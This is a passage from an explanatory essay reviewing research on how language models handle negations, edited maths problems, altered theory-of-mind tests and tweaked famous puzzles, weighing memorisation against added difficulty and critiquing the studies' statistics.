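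On NMoNLI, a related set, BERT and RoBERTa both scored 6.0% after training on ordinary SNLI pairs. This is far below chance, so their errors must have been systematic, and they probably gave the label that would have been right without the negation. When Tan and Blanco trained such models on the two benchmarks' own training sets instead, accuracy exceeded 99% on several of the test subsets. The models could therefore learn to use a negation when their training required it, which ordinary SNLI pairs evidently had not. Such training helped less on CondaQA, where UnifiedQA-v2-3B still failed more than half of the sets after training on thousands of the benchmark's questions.

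### A "not" in the question

The negation can also go into the question. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to questions from six benchmarks on facts, logical reasoning and images. For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which any city other than Madrid is a reasonable answer. They then counted how often a model changed its answer to questions it had originally answered correctly.

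When a negation ruled out a model's original answer, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in 48.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3%. In the other cases, they repeated the answer that had been ruled out. The six open models changed their answers in 28.9% to 62.6% of cases, and the best of them, Gemma 3-27B, did better than both commercial models. When a model did change its answer, the new one was nearly always of the right type, such as another city when the original answer was a city.

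The open models were more likely to repeat their original answer when they were more confident in it. One would expect the opposite if a model used its knowledge to decide what to exclude. Yoon's team looked for the cause inside Gemma 3-12B and found that a negation shifts the model's internal values in a similar direction across questions. When they subtracted this shift, the model returned to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. The shift weakens the parts of the network that retrieve "Madrid" and strengthens those that promote a favoured alternative, such as "Paris". If the support for "Madrid" is strong enough, the model repeats it despite this weakening.

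These rates probably overstate the practical problem. The researchers checked that their questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but people rarely ask questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" A person might take the "not" for a slip and answer "Madrid" to be helpful, and a chat model might do the same. Human scores on the same questions would show how much this matters. The objection applies less to CondaQA, because its negations occur in ordinary encyclopaedia text and people answer its questions well.

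### Why do these tasks lag behind sentiment?

Part of the difference is arithmetic, because larger sets give a model more chances to fail. With 90% accuracy and independent errors, a model should pass 81% of pairs but only 66% of sets of four. So CondaQA's scores for all four passages look worse than IMDb's scores for pairs even when the model is equally accurate. But the pair scores are low as well. Llama-3.3-70B passed 62.8% of the scope pairs, fewer than the 77.8% of IMDb pairs that BERT passed in 2020. (Accuracy itself also limits consistency, which is why Johnson and Marasović applied their relative consistency to CondaQA's pairs.)

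The number of possible answers matters for DROP, because a model that has failed to follow the passage is unlikely to guess the right number, while a model that is unsure about a film review has an even chance of guessing correctly. But it can't explain the results on CondaQA, where 97% of the answers are "yes", "no" or "don't know". It explains the results of Yoon and colleagues even less, since almost any change of answer would have counted as a success.

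Long passages are not an obvious cause either, since CondaQA's average only about 130 words. Its questions are long, though, averaging 24 words, and one of the trained models did worse on longer questions, while people still answered them reliably.

Gill and colleagues provide some evidence that the wording of the questions affects consistency. They had GPT-4-Turbo write new questions and edits for CondaQA passages under much the same rules, then kept only the valid ones. The model's questions tended to be much shorter than the crowdworkers'. o3-mini was consistent on 52.3% of the new sets and 41.9% of the human-written ones, and GPT-4o on 47.7% and 37.2%. Llama-3.3-70B did worse on the new sets, at 36.4% compared with 51.2% on the human-written ones. Judging by the percentages, there were only 43 or 44 sets of each kind, so the individual comparisons are weak. On DROP, where the edits added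 a step of reasoning, all five models tested were more consistent on the machine-written version, and GPT-4-Turbo's own score doubled from 28% to 56%. Edited benchmarks written by a model may therefore make other models look more robust than they are.

Faulty items may account for some of the failures. In the same study, NLP researchers judged 31 of CondaQA's human-written questions and their edits against the original guidelines. They accepted 58.1% of the questions and 61.3% of the scope edits. But an item that breaks the guidelines can still have a correct recorded answer, and the people who answered CondaQA's questions usually agreed with each other.

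The most likely remaining cause is the kind of reading these questions require. A film review tends to express its verdict several times, and the editors of 2020 often changed more than one of the words that carried it. In CondaQA, the answer can depend on a single phrase and on general knowledge about what that phrase implies. For example, one passage says that the politician Disraeli invented a grand ancestry because he could not accept his middle-class birth, and the question is whether a biography that explored his middle-class upbringing would have flattered him. The passage does not mention such a biography, so the model has to infer from the negation how Disraeli felt about his background, and then how he would have felt about the book.

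## What happens when an edit makes a maths problem's usual solution fail?

Strong models mostly cope when an edit changes the numbers in a maths problem, but they lose many more points when the edit makes the usual method fail. In a test from early 2025, three reasoning models lost 14 to 16 points on such edits and GPT-4o lost 28. The edited problems were also harder, so some loss was to be expected. It is less clear how much of the loss comes from models applying a remembered method where it no longer works.

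Editors have more control over maths problems than over passages that test negation. When a model wrongly answers a question about an edited CondaQA passage, it may have missed the edit or failed to infer its consequences. In a maths problem, the editor can change the answer while keeping the solution method the same, or change a few words so that the method no longer works.

### Edits that change only numbers or names

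In describing RE-IMAGINE, its system for generating edited problems, Microsoft Research reasons that changing a problem's numbers doesn't make the correct solution any harder, so a robust model should score the same with and without the change.

*Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (Srivastava, M B and colleagues, 2024) turns problems from MATH, a benchmark of American high-school competition problems, into short programs that produce any number of copies with new values and correct answers. One original problem is to find the probability that the two E's in a random arrangement of "SIXTEEN" are not next to each other, which is 5/7. The program replaces the word with another string containing two E's, and the answer for a string of *n* letters is (*n* − 2)/*n*. GPT-4 solved the original but only one of its three copies.

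The team converted 2,060 of the 5,000 test problems into this set, which later work calls Functional-MATH, and reported a "reasoning gap" of 58% to 80% across its models. The gap is the percentage by which a model's score falls when a problem counts only if the model solves the original and all three copies, so it compares accuracy with consistency and is not an accuracy gap. GPT-4's score fell from 26.0% to 10.8%, a drop of 15.2 points, or 58% of the starting score. The 10.8% includes 239 problems that the team could not vary, which GPT-4 passed by solving only the original. Without them, GPT-4 solved 1,060 originals and also solved all three copies for 302 of these, or 28%.

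Some of the copies were harder than their originals. In one original, each of two spinners lands on a small number, and the question is how likely the product is to be a two-digit even number. The program for this problem can produce labels of up to five digits, and it can add labels to the first spinner while the text still gives it four sections. On all three copies, GPT-4 replied "NO SOLUTION", as Srivastava's team had told it to if it didn't know the answer. The team took this as a sign that GPT-4's correct answer to the original was spurious, but the copies may have just been laborious or contradictory. The prompt didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning, and the team expected better prompts to reduce the gap.

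Edits to easier problems had smaller effects. For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, into templates and filled each one with 50 different sets of names and numbers. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 scored higher on the originals than on the new versions. The small model Gemma2-9b-it fell from 87.0% to 79.1%, but GPT-4o barely changed, from 95.0% to 94.9%, and o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, rose from 93.0% to 94.5%. New numbers lowered scores more than new names did. Mirzadeh's team suggested that some models had seen the originals in training, and that language models imitate familiar solution steps instead of reasoning formally.

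The statistical evidence for a general drop in scores is weak. A score of 87% on 100 questions has a standard error of 3.4 points, but Mirzadeh's team treated the score on the original questions as exact when testing whether the new scores differed from it. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected to this in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts). Mirzadeh's team kept its assumptions but acknowledged that the drops are not significant under its critics' assumptions. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, a re-analysis with 20 open models, also found that many of the drops were statistically weak. It attributed them partly to biases in the new dataset, but also identified specific weaknesses in some models.

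The effect of extra difficulty is much clearer. In one template, the price of a phone call falls after ten minutes. Mirzadeh's team made it harder by adding a second price cut and then a discount on large bills. When the team added two such conditions to templates, accuracy fell from 79.1% to 41.8% for Gemma2-9b-it and from 94.9% to 88.0% for GPT-4o, but rose from 92.7% to 94.0% for o1-preview, a larger reasoning model.

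### Irrelevant details

The largest drops in scores in *GSM-Symbolic* came from adding a detail that has no effect on the answer. In one of these GSM-NoOp questions, Oliver picks kiwis over three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis from the total. Such additions lowered GPT-4o's score from 94.9% to 63.1% and o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%.

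*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated this test in March 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of Mirzadeh's team worked, had not released the GSM-NoOp questions, so the experimenters had Opus 4.6 write 945 new ones. Scores fell by almost as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each added detail was irrelevant, and only 117 questions passed. On those, the models lost at most two points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero. The experimenters concluded that, in the rejected questions, the models had reasonably guessed that the added details were meant to affect the answer.

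This explanation is plausible for some questions, but the filter may have removed fair ones too. It rejected a question with a remark that the goods had been on sale for €12 "last month", which a careful reader would normally ignore. A second filter, using Opus 4.6, was less strict and kept 36% of the questions, again with no measurable drop. But both judges were language models, and a detail that misleads one model may look ambiguous to another for the same reason. Human judges would be a better check.

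Ambiguity is a less plausible explanation for errors when the added sentence has nothing to do with the problem. In *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences from other GSM8K problems. For example, a question about the profit on a renovated house gained the sentence "He runs 60 meters each sprint." Adding one such sentence lowered the score of o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model, from 97.4% to 95.7%, and gemma-2-9b-it's from 81.3% to 71.3%. When the inserted sentences outnumbered the original ones two to one, o3 still scored 93.9%, but gemma-2-9b-it fell to 32.1%.

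Sun's team also deleted the final sentence of each problem, which normally contains the question. The models still gave the expected answer to 20% to 40% of the problems. The team saw this as a sign of memorisation, and it resembles the success of the SNLI classifier that received only the hypothesis. But the models may also have inferred the missing question from the rest of the problem. If a story gives the cost of a house, the cost of repairs and the rise in value, profit is the obvious thing to calculate.

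Newer sets of this kind change more of the story. *GSM-SEM*, from May 2026, generates new versions of GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic problems with different entities and relationships, but keeps the calculation and the answer. So a model that has memorised the original answer could still get the edited problem right.

### Simple edits and hard edits

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, tested what happens when the method has to change as well as the answer. Twelve PhD students with strong mathematical backgrounds edited 279 problems from level 5, the most difficult of the five levels in MATH. They wrote two versions of each problem, changing as little of the text as possible:

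- A *simple edit* changes the answer but leaves the original method usable. Most of these edits change a number.
- A *hard edit* changes the problem so that the original method fails and the solver needs a more demanding one. An editor might raise the degree of a polynomial, remove a symmetry that had simplified the problem, or make a number so large that nobody could check every case by hand.

A second annotator checked each answer. Huang's team then rechecked every problem on which o1-mini's answer differed from the answer key. The models received no worked examples and wrote out their reasoning before answering. The team allowed no tools, because a short program that tries every possibility would solve many of the problems. The scores may therefore understate what a model can do with access to a code interpreter.

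The table shows four of the 18 models, with scores in per cent. The last two columns, calculated from these scores, give the accuracy gap in points and the error rate on hard edits divided by the error rate on originals.

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit | Gap, original to hard | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.27 | 94.98 | 78.49 | 15.8 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 67.03 | 62.01 | 39.43 | 27.6 | 1.8 |
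| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.52 | 58.42 | 38.71 | 25.8 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.56 | 31.54 | 10.04 | 26.5 | 1.4 |

The abstract of *MATH-Perturb* reports a 16.49-point drop for o1-mini. This is the difference between its scores on simple and hard edits (94.98 − 78.49), which is slightly larger than the gap between its scores on the original problems and the hard edits.

Simple edits didn't lower o1-mini's score, but they lowered the other three models' scores by 5 or 6 points. Huang and colleagues saw no drops like those on Functional-MATH and took this as a sign of progress. There probably has been progress, but the comparison exaggerates it, because the Functional-MATH drops were relative and a model had to solve four versions of each problem to get credit for it.

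MetaMath-13B, an older model specialised in maths, had evidently memorised the answers or exact solutions to many of the MATH training problems without being able to adapt them. Of the 279 originals, 164 come from MATH's training set, which developers are free to use, and 115 come from its test set. The model solved 32.3% of the training problems but only 5.2% of the test problems. After simple edits, it solved 7.3% of the training problems and 7.8% of the test problems, so its advantage on the training problems disappeared.

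The scores of o1-mini show no such pattern. Its accuracy fell by 14.6 points on hard edits of training problems and by 17.4 points on hard edits of test problems. If solutions from the training set had misled it, its accuracy should have fallen more on the edited training problems. But the original test problems have been public since 2021, so o1-mini's training data may have included both sets of original problems.

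### How a correct step restores the old answer

In one of the original problems, three of ten people sitting at a round table are chosen at random to give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three are in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people out of ten. Ten of these choices are consecutive, because each person is in the middle of exactly one such group. The probability is therefore 10/120 = 1/12.

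In the hard edit, the three people present in a specific order. The solver must now find the probability that the first and second presenters were sitting next to each other and that the second and third were too, which requires the second presenter to be in the middle seat. The second presenter can be any of the ten people, and the two neighbours can present first and third in either order, so 20 of the 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices meet the condition. The probability is 20/720 = 1/36.

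Claude 3.5 Sonnet restated both conditions correctly, then inferred that all three people must be sitting consecutively. This is true, but the middle person must also present second, which happens in only two of the six possible orders. Claude replaced the two conditions with this weaker one, which turned the edited problem back into the original, and its answer was again 1/12.

Huang's team ran this problem 20 more times. Claude got it right in 10 runs, and the team attributed three of the 10 wrong answers to this mistake. So Claude was capable of noticing the new condition and usually did not fail in this way.

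In the team's example for o1-mini, the model makes a different kind of error. The original problem asks for all integers *n* for which ⌊*n*²/4⌋ − ⌊*n*/2⌋² = 2, where the brackets mean rounding down. The hard edit changes the equation to ⌊*n*²/9⌋ − ⌊*n*/3⌋² = 2 and asks for only the smallest such integer, which is 10. In 5 of 20 runs, o1-mini used a method that worked for the new equation but gave both solutions, 10 and 13, as the original problem would have required. Huang and colleagues think the model had memorised what the original asked for. It could also be a more general habit, since problems with equations like this often ask for every solution.

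### Is the gap smaller or larger for a stronger model?

In the table, GPT-4o's error rate rises more in percentage points, but o1-mini's rises more in proportion to where it started. GPT-4o's error rate rises by 27.6 points, from 33.0% to 60.6%, which is 1.8 times as high. The error rate of o1-mini rises by 15.8 points, from 5.7% to 21.5%, which is 3.8 times as high.

The point gap is more useful for estimating how many extra problems a model will get wrong. On the hard edits, o1-mini solved 44 fewer of the 279 problems than it did on the originals, and GPT-4o solved 77 fewer. The error ratio is useful for judging how far a score on the originals can mislead. Based on its original score, o1-mini would be expected to fail one problem in 17, but it failed more than one in five of the hard edits.

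Neither figure is a fair way to rank the two models for robustness. GPT-4o got a third of the originals wrong, so its error rate could at most have tripled. o1-mini's ratio is based on only 16 errors on the originals, and five more would have lowered it from 3.8 to 2.9.

In a standard model from educational testing, making a question harder divides everyone's odds of success by the same factor. From originals to hard edits, the odds of a correct answer fall by a factor of 4.5 for o1-mini, 3.1 for GPT-4o, 2.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5.2 for Llama-3.1-8B. The strongest and weakest of the four models have the two largest factors, so this measure gives no sign that hard edits affect strong models in particular. A general increase in difficulty could explain much of the pattern.

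### Memorised methods or harder problems?

Huang's team designed the hard edits to require deeper mathematics, so even a model that had never seen the original problems would be expected to score lower on the edited ones, just as GPT-4o did worse on GSM-Symbolic templates with extra conditions. A drop in accuracy alone therefore can't show that a model has memorised a method.

Huang and colleagues base their case for memorisation mainly on the models' errors. They looked at problems where a model had solved the original or the simple edit but failed the hard edit, of which there were 56 for o1-mini and 115 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After inspecting 20 errors per model, they estimated that memorisation caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's. The other errors included faulty arithmetic, missed cases and unjustified claims.

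These percentages correspond to eight errors for o1-mini and five for Claude. If the inspected errors were a random sample, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 22% to 61% for o1-mini and from 11% to 47% for Claude. The sample is large enough to show that such errors are not rare, provided the team classified them correctly, but too small to show that they make up a larger share of a stronger model's errors. Huang and colleagues nevertheless expect them to become the next bottleneck as models improve. If 40% of all 56 of o1-mini's failures were of this kind, they would account for about 22 problems, or 8 points of accuracy, with a confidence interval of 4 to 12 points. On this estimate, memorisation and greater difficulty each explain a substantial part of the 15.8-point gap.

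The classification also requires judgement. A model may overlook a condition because it has memorised a version of the problem without it, or because it often overlooks conditions in general, and the written solutions can look the same. One could distinguish these causes by counting how often models overlook conditions in unfamiliar problems of the same difficulty.

Counting the errors that reproduce the original problem's answer requires no such judgement. On hard edits, 9 of o1-mini's 60 errors (15%), 14 of GPT-4o's 169 (8%) and 13 of Claude's 171 (8%) matched that answer. Some of these matches may be coincidences, and the count misses errors like o1-mini's "10 and 13", where the model kept the original question but gave a different answer. Across all 18 models, Huang's team found only one case of a model giving identical responses to an original problem and its edited version, so copying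 whole solutions does not explain the errors.

The team also tried giving each model the original problem and its solution as a worked example. On simple edits, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 62.0% to 77.1% and Claude's from 58.4% to 83.2%. On hard edits, GPT-4o gained only 3.6 points. The example had no net effect on o1-mini, which newly solved 24 problems and newly failed 24 others. Huang and colleagues attribute the new failures to the misleading example. But o1-mini's answers also varied between runs on the same prompt, so some of the 48 changes would probably have happened without the example. Running the same prompt twice would show how many answers change by chance.

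Another of their comparisons suggests that the original solution helps more than it misleads. On hard edits, o1-mini scored 78.5% when the worked example was the original problem and 76.0% when it was an unrelated problem from the same subject. GPT-4o scored 43.0% with the original problem and 37.3% with the unrelated one. This agrees with what Wang and colleagues found when they used edited inference pairs as worked examples.

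All 18 models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would do on the hard edits. Newer models' scores would also be hard to interpret, because any edit that demands a more difficult method can lower a score even if memorisation plays no part. Greater difficulty can't explain a failure when the edit makes the problem easier, as in some altered versions of famous puzzles.

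## Why do models miss small changes to famous puzzles and tests?

Language models often give the usual answer to a famous puzzle after a small edit has made that answer wrong, even when the edit makes the puzzle trivial. In tests published in 2025, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then among the strongest models, got between 26% and 42% of such edited puzzles wrong. Added difficulty can't explain these errors, though it may explain much of the drop in accuracy on the hard edits in *MATH-Perturb*. Most of the puzzle errors seem to come from recall of the original puzzle, although a model may sometimes treat the edit as a typo and answer the original question.

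### One changed detail in a false-belief test

Psychologists use false-belief tests to study theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people know, believe and want. In one test, a child learns that a crayon box contains sweets, then has to say what someone who hasn't looked inside will expect to find. Kosinski adapted such tests for language models and reported that GPT-3.5 did about as well as nine-year-old children.

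In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. When GPT-3.5 completed the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of", it gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. This is the right answer, because Sam has only the label to go by.

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed the story so that Sam no longer had reason to believe the bag's "chocolate" label. When the bag was made of transparent plastic and Sam could see the popcorn inside, GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%. The probability was 98% when Sam couldn't read, 97% when a friend she believed had told her to ignore the label, and 87% when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself.

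A second classic test gave similar results. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves it to a box. GPT-3.5 correctly expected John to look in the basket. But it also expected him to look there when both containers were transparent, and when Mark had phoned to say he was going to move the cat. In the simplest edit, Ullman asked where Mark thought the cat was. Mark had put it in the box himself, yet GPT-3.5 gave "basket" a probability of 99%.

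Eight hand-picked edits can't show how often a model fails, but Ullman argued that a few clear failures should count for more than a high average. If a program can multiply 5 by 5 but not 213 by 261, it has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply. His own results also depended on trivial details. When the story ended with Sam delighted to have found the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn over chocolate by 58% to 36% in completing "She loves eating". An extra space before one of the sentences made chocolate the more likely answer.

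In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 14 stories with the transparent-container edit, running each story 20 times. In one story, Anna is delighted to find a transparent container of ice cream labeled "jam", and the model has to choose which of the two she loves eating. Kosinski reported that GPT-4 solved 90% of the unedited stories. On the edited ones, both models chose correctly only about 20% of the time, far less often than they would have by guessing.

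The team then spelled out the reasoning one step at a time. Replacing "transparent" with "see-through", or adding that anyone can see inside, made no difference for GPT-4. Its accuracy rose to 40% when the story also stated that Anna looks at the container after reading the label, and to 90% when it stated that she looks and "recognizes what is inside". An almost identical sentence, in which she recognizes what the label says, raised accuracy to only 27%, so the improvement did not come from the story's extra length.

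Pi and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 had failed to infer that people who look at a transparent container will recognise its contents. They also concluded that modern models do more than match patterns. This is reasonable, since GPT-4 did use that fact once the story stated it. But the experiment doesn't rule out recall as a cause of the original failure. A model might learn from many such stories that characters believe labels, and keep to that rule until the text flatly contradicts it. Stories that require the same inference without resembling the famous test would help to separate the two explanations.

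According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4's training data probably included the published theory-of-mind tests. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, report that later models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini solve many of the standard tests but remain unreliable after simple changes. Their evidence comes from 2023 and 2024 studies, so it is a poor guide to current models.

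### The same easy puzzle in three versions

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made the missing comparison for logic puzzles. They took 97 well-known puzzles from the internet and created "unpuzzles" by changing as little of the text as possible to make each answer obvious. They then had a language model rewrite 64 of the unpuzzles in new settings with the same logic and answers, and checked the results.

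One puzzle went through these three versions:

- *Original.* An island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can all of them end up the same colour?
- *Edited.* The island has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. The rest is unchanged.
- *Re-set.* There are 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans. When fans of two different teams meet, both become fans of the third. Can everyone end up supporting one team?

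In the original puzzle, the chameleons can never all become the same colour. Each meeting removes one chameleon from each of two colours and adds two to the third, so the difference in number between any two colours either stays the same or changes by 3. If all the chameleons were one colour, the other two colours would both be at zero, and the difference between them would be zero. The differences at the start are 2, 2 and 4, and changes of 3 can't bring any of these to zero.

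In the edited version, the answer is yes. Each purple chameleon meets a yellow one, and after 15 meetings all 47 are maroon. The re-set version works the same way, with 31 meetings between Spurs and Arsenal fans.

Gemini 1.5 Pro answered "no" to the edited version. It began the original puzzle's proof, which uses remainders after division by 3, but reached the familiar conclusion through a mistake. Both 47 and the starting number of maroon chameleons, 17, leave a remainder of 2, but Gemini gave the remainder for 47 as 1 and so ruled out an all-maroon island. OpenAI's o1 used the same kind of proof without the mistake. It correctly concluded that the proof no longer excluded this outcome and answered "yes", without mentioning that the purple and yellow chameleons could pair off. Its answer was right, but its argument was incomplete, because an outcome that the proof doesn't exclude may still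 be impossible to reach.

The table shows the scores of seven models in per cent. Human graders marked the answers to the full set of 97 puzzles.

| Model | Original (97) | Edited (97) | Edited (64) | Re-set (64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 33 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4 | 38.1 | 53 | 70 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 | 55 | 63 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | 67 | 73 |
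| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 55 | 66 |
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 75 | 80 |

All ten models that took the full set did worse on the easy puzzles than on the hard ones. The accuracy gap ranged from 13.4 points for o3 to 61.9 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. (The text of the study gives a range of 9.1 to 54 points, which doesn't match its own table of scores.)

### Why the re-set version points to recall

If a model fails the edited chameleon puzzle because it can't work out that two equal groups can pair off, it should also fail the football version, which requires the same step. If it fails because the familiar wording leads it to the stored solution, it should do better on the football version, because there is no famous puzzle about football fans.

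Malek and colleagues found the second pattern in all nine models they tested on the re-set puzzles. GPT-4o gained 19 points, but o3 gained only 5, or three puzzles. The models still got many re-set puzzles wrong, so recall can't be their only problem. They may also have recognised some of the famous puzzles in the new setting.

The way the team chose its puzzles complicates the comparison, because it widens the difference between edited and re-set scores. The team told the people who wrote the unpuzzles to check that large models still gave the old solution, and to try another edit if they didn't. Bowman warned about this practice, which lowers scores on the edited puzzles by construction. The team applied the opposite filter to the re-set puzzles, keeping a rewritten version only if the model that had rewritten it could solve it. This second filter can't have been very strict in effect,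 however, because o1 was one of the rewriting models and later solved only 59% of the finished set.

The written solutions provide evidence that doesn't depend on this comparison. Four annotators checked them for material from the original puzzle or its solution that didn't fit the edited puzzle. They found it in 32 of o1's 39 wrong answers, and 22 of those 32 reproduced the original solution almost exactly. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they found it in 30 of 36 wrong answers, and 20 of those 30 were near-exact copies. Across the eight models whose solutions they could analyse, the share of wrong answers containing such material ranged from 73% to 91%. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang and colleagues attributed only 40% of the o1-mini errors they inspected to memorisation. The annotators knew what they were looking for, and a leftover step doesn't always cause the error, but when a model copies almost the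 whole original solution, memorisation is very likely the cause.

Some of the copied solutions openly contradict the puzzle. In a riddle about ducks, the edit turns one of the birds into a chicken, which changes the correct answer from three ducks to five. o1 still answered three, claiming that "Chicken" was a nickname for one of the ducks.

The human-graded accuracy gap of 13.4 points is probably a better estimate for o3 than the result on the 64 puzzles with a re-set version, where it scored 73% on the originals and 75% on the edited copies. The original scores on this smaller set are doubtful because they conflict with the full results. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 91 of all 97 originals but only 72% of the smaller set, or 46 of 64, so it would have had to solve 45 of the remaining 33. The two sets of scores must therefore come from different answers or different grading.

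### Other puzzles, other editors

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants written for the study. The strongest models were nearly perfect on the original puzzles. Three people judged six commercial models' answers to the variants. Of these models, o3 did best, with 59.7% right, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 58.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 54.4%. GPT-4o got 29.5%.

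In one variant, a condemned man must choose between a room of raging fires, a room of trained shooters and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three days. In the familiar version, the lions haven't eaten for three years, so they are dead. One model still gave the lions as its answer to the variant, on the grounds that three days without food would leave them dead or too weak to hurt him. The model had evidently processed the new number, but it fitted the facts to the memorized answer.

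A small open model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, got 74 of the 149 variants right, compared with 44 for GPT-4o. A program graded the open models' answers, but it agreed with human graders about 96% of the time, so grading errors are unlikely to explain a difference of 30 puzzles. Larger and generally stronger models evidently don't always do better on these variants. Qwen may have done better because a smaller model memorises fewer of the original puzzles, although the other four small models scored between 33 and 48.

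Some of the recorded answers in this set are disputable. In one variant, a man calls his dog from across a river on a hot, rainy day. The dog crosses without using the bridge or wetting its fur, while the man gets soaked. The usual answer is that the river is frozen, but the recorded answer to the variant is that the dog is bald. Graders had to mark any answer that differed from the recorded one wrong, even if it was plausible, so scores on the variants may be somewhat too low.

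The largest drops come from RoR-Bench, a Chinese benchmark presented in *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Seventeen people collected brain-teasers and children's reasoning puzzles from the internet, then edited each one so that it looked much the same but required a completely different approach. Changing only the numbers was not enough. At least one moderator checked each pair for errors and ambiguity. The set contains 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs with an image.

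Many of the problems are simple school arithmetic. In one example, a boat that moves at 15 km/h in still water travels downstream for 8 hours with a current of 3 km/h, and the question is how long the return takes. The boat covers 18 × 8 = 144 km and comes back at 12 km/h, so the answer is 12 hours. In the edited version, the boat *drifts* downstream. Only the current moves it, so it covers 3 × 8 = 24 km and needs 2 hours to return. o1 still answered 12 hours. It also failed when "floating" replaced "drifting", but it identified the difference when the problem contained both words.

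Yan and colleagues tested 23 models on the text problems and ran two of them both with and without extended reasoning. The average score fell from 72.9% on the originals to 20.9% on the edited problems. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86.5% to 22.7%, and o3-mini from 86.0% to 24.9%. The best score on the edited problems was o1's 29.9%.

These failures also persisted across repeated attempts. o1 had five attempts at each edited problem and solved only 43% of them at least once. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right in half of its repeated runs on the hard edit about ten people at a round table.

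The original problems had to be ones that leading models solve well, which raises the scores on the originals and widens the gap a little. This selection can hardly explain most of a 52-point gap, because the edited problems are mostly elementary too.

The image problems also suggest that models rely on recall. Many of these problems use a well-known optical illusion but edit the question. GPT-4.5 scored 91.2% on the originals and 17.9% on the edited versions, while Amazon's Nova-Pro scored 60.4% and 51.6%. Yan's team read the answers and found that the OpenAI models were much more likely to identify the famous illusion, which helped them with the usual question but hurt them when the question had changed.

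### Did the models take the edit for a slip?

A person who receives a famous puzzle with one odd detail may assume the detail is a mistake and answer the usual question to be helpful. A model that does the same isn't failing to reason. Tests that move the altered puzzle to a new setting can't rule out this explanation, because a model that doesn't recognise the puzzle has no reason to treat the detail as a mistake. Scores should improve in the new setting whether the model had been recalling the usual answer or correcting a supposed mistake.

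Some edits look like writing mistakes. In a puzzle from Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle and each picks a direction at random. The probability that two of them collide is 3/4. In the edited version, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so the probability is zero. GPT, Gemini and Claude all answered 3/4. One response explicitly interpreted the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", which is probably what most people would mean if they wrote that sentence.

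The grading of RoR-Bench also gives the objection some support. GPT-4o graded responses by comparing them with the recorded answers. Unless instructed not to question the recorded answer, it tended to object to the problem instead of assessing the response. This suggests that a model may treat an edited condition as an error even when it is given the correct answer.

Other failures don't fit this explanation. Nobody would take "The bag is made of transparent plastic, so you can see what is inside" for a typing error, yet GPT-3.5 ignored it in Ullman's test. In one of the unpuzzles, four people with supplies, weighing 290 kg in all, want to cross a river. The boat holds 100 kg in the original and 300 kg in the edited version, so one crossing is now enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added up the weights and stated that the total was within the limit, but then claimed that they couldn't all go at once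 because the boat could carry only 300 kg. It proposed five crossings, one with 170 kg on board. That load exceeds the original limit, so Claude can't have assumed that 300 was a misprint for 100.

Yan and colleagues tested the objection by telling the models in the prompt that the problem was guaranteed to be correct and that they should follow its literal meaning. The average score on the edited problems rose by less than 5 points, to about 26%. On the original problems, the average fell by about 3 points. Half of that fall came from one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which dropped from 81.9% to 44.4% because it had become too literal in some cases. For example, it refused to say whether a coin game was fair because the problem didn't define fairness.

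With this instruction added to both halves of the set, the average gap was still about 44 points. o1's score on edited problems rose from 29.9% to 41.0% while its score on originals stayed the same, closing about a fifth of its 56-point gap, but DeepSeek-R1 gained less than 4 points. These figures are only a rough guide to how much charitable reading matters, because the instruction may have made some models more careful in general, and a model may still correct supposed slips despite it.

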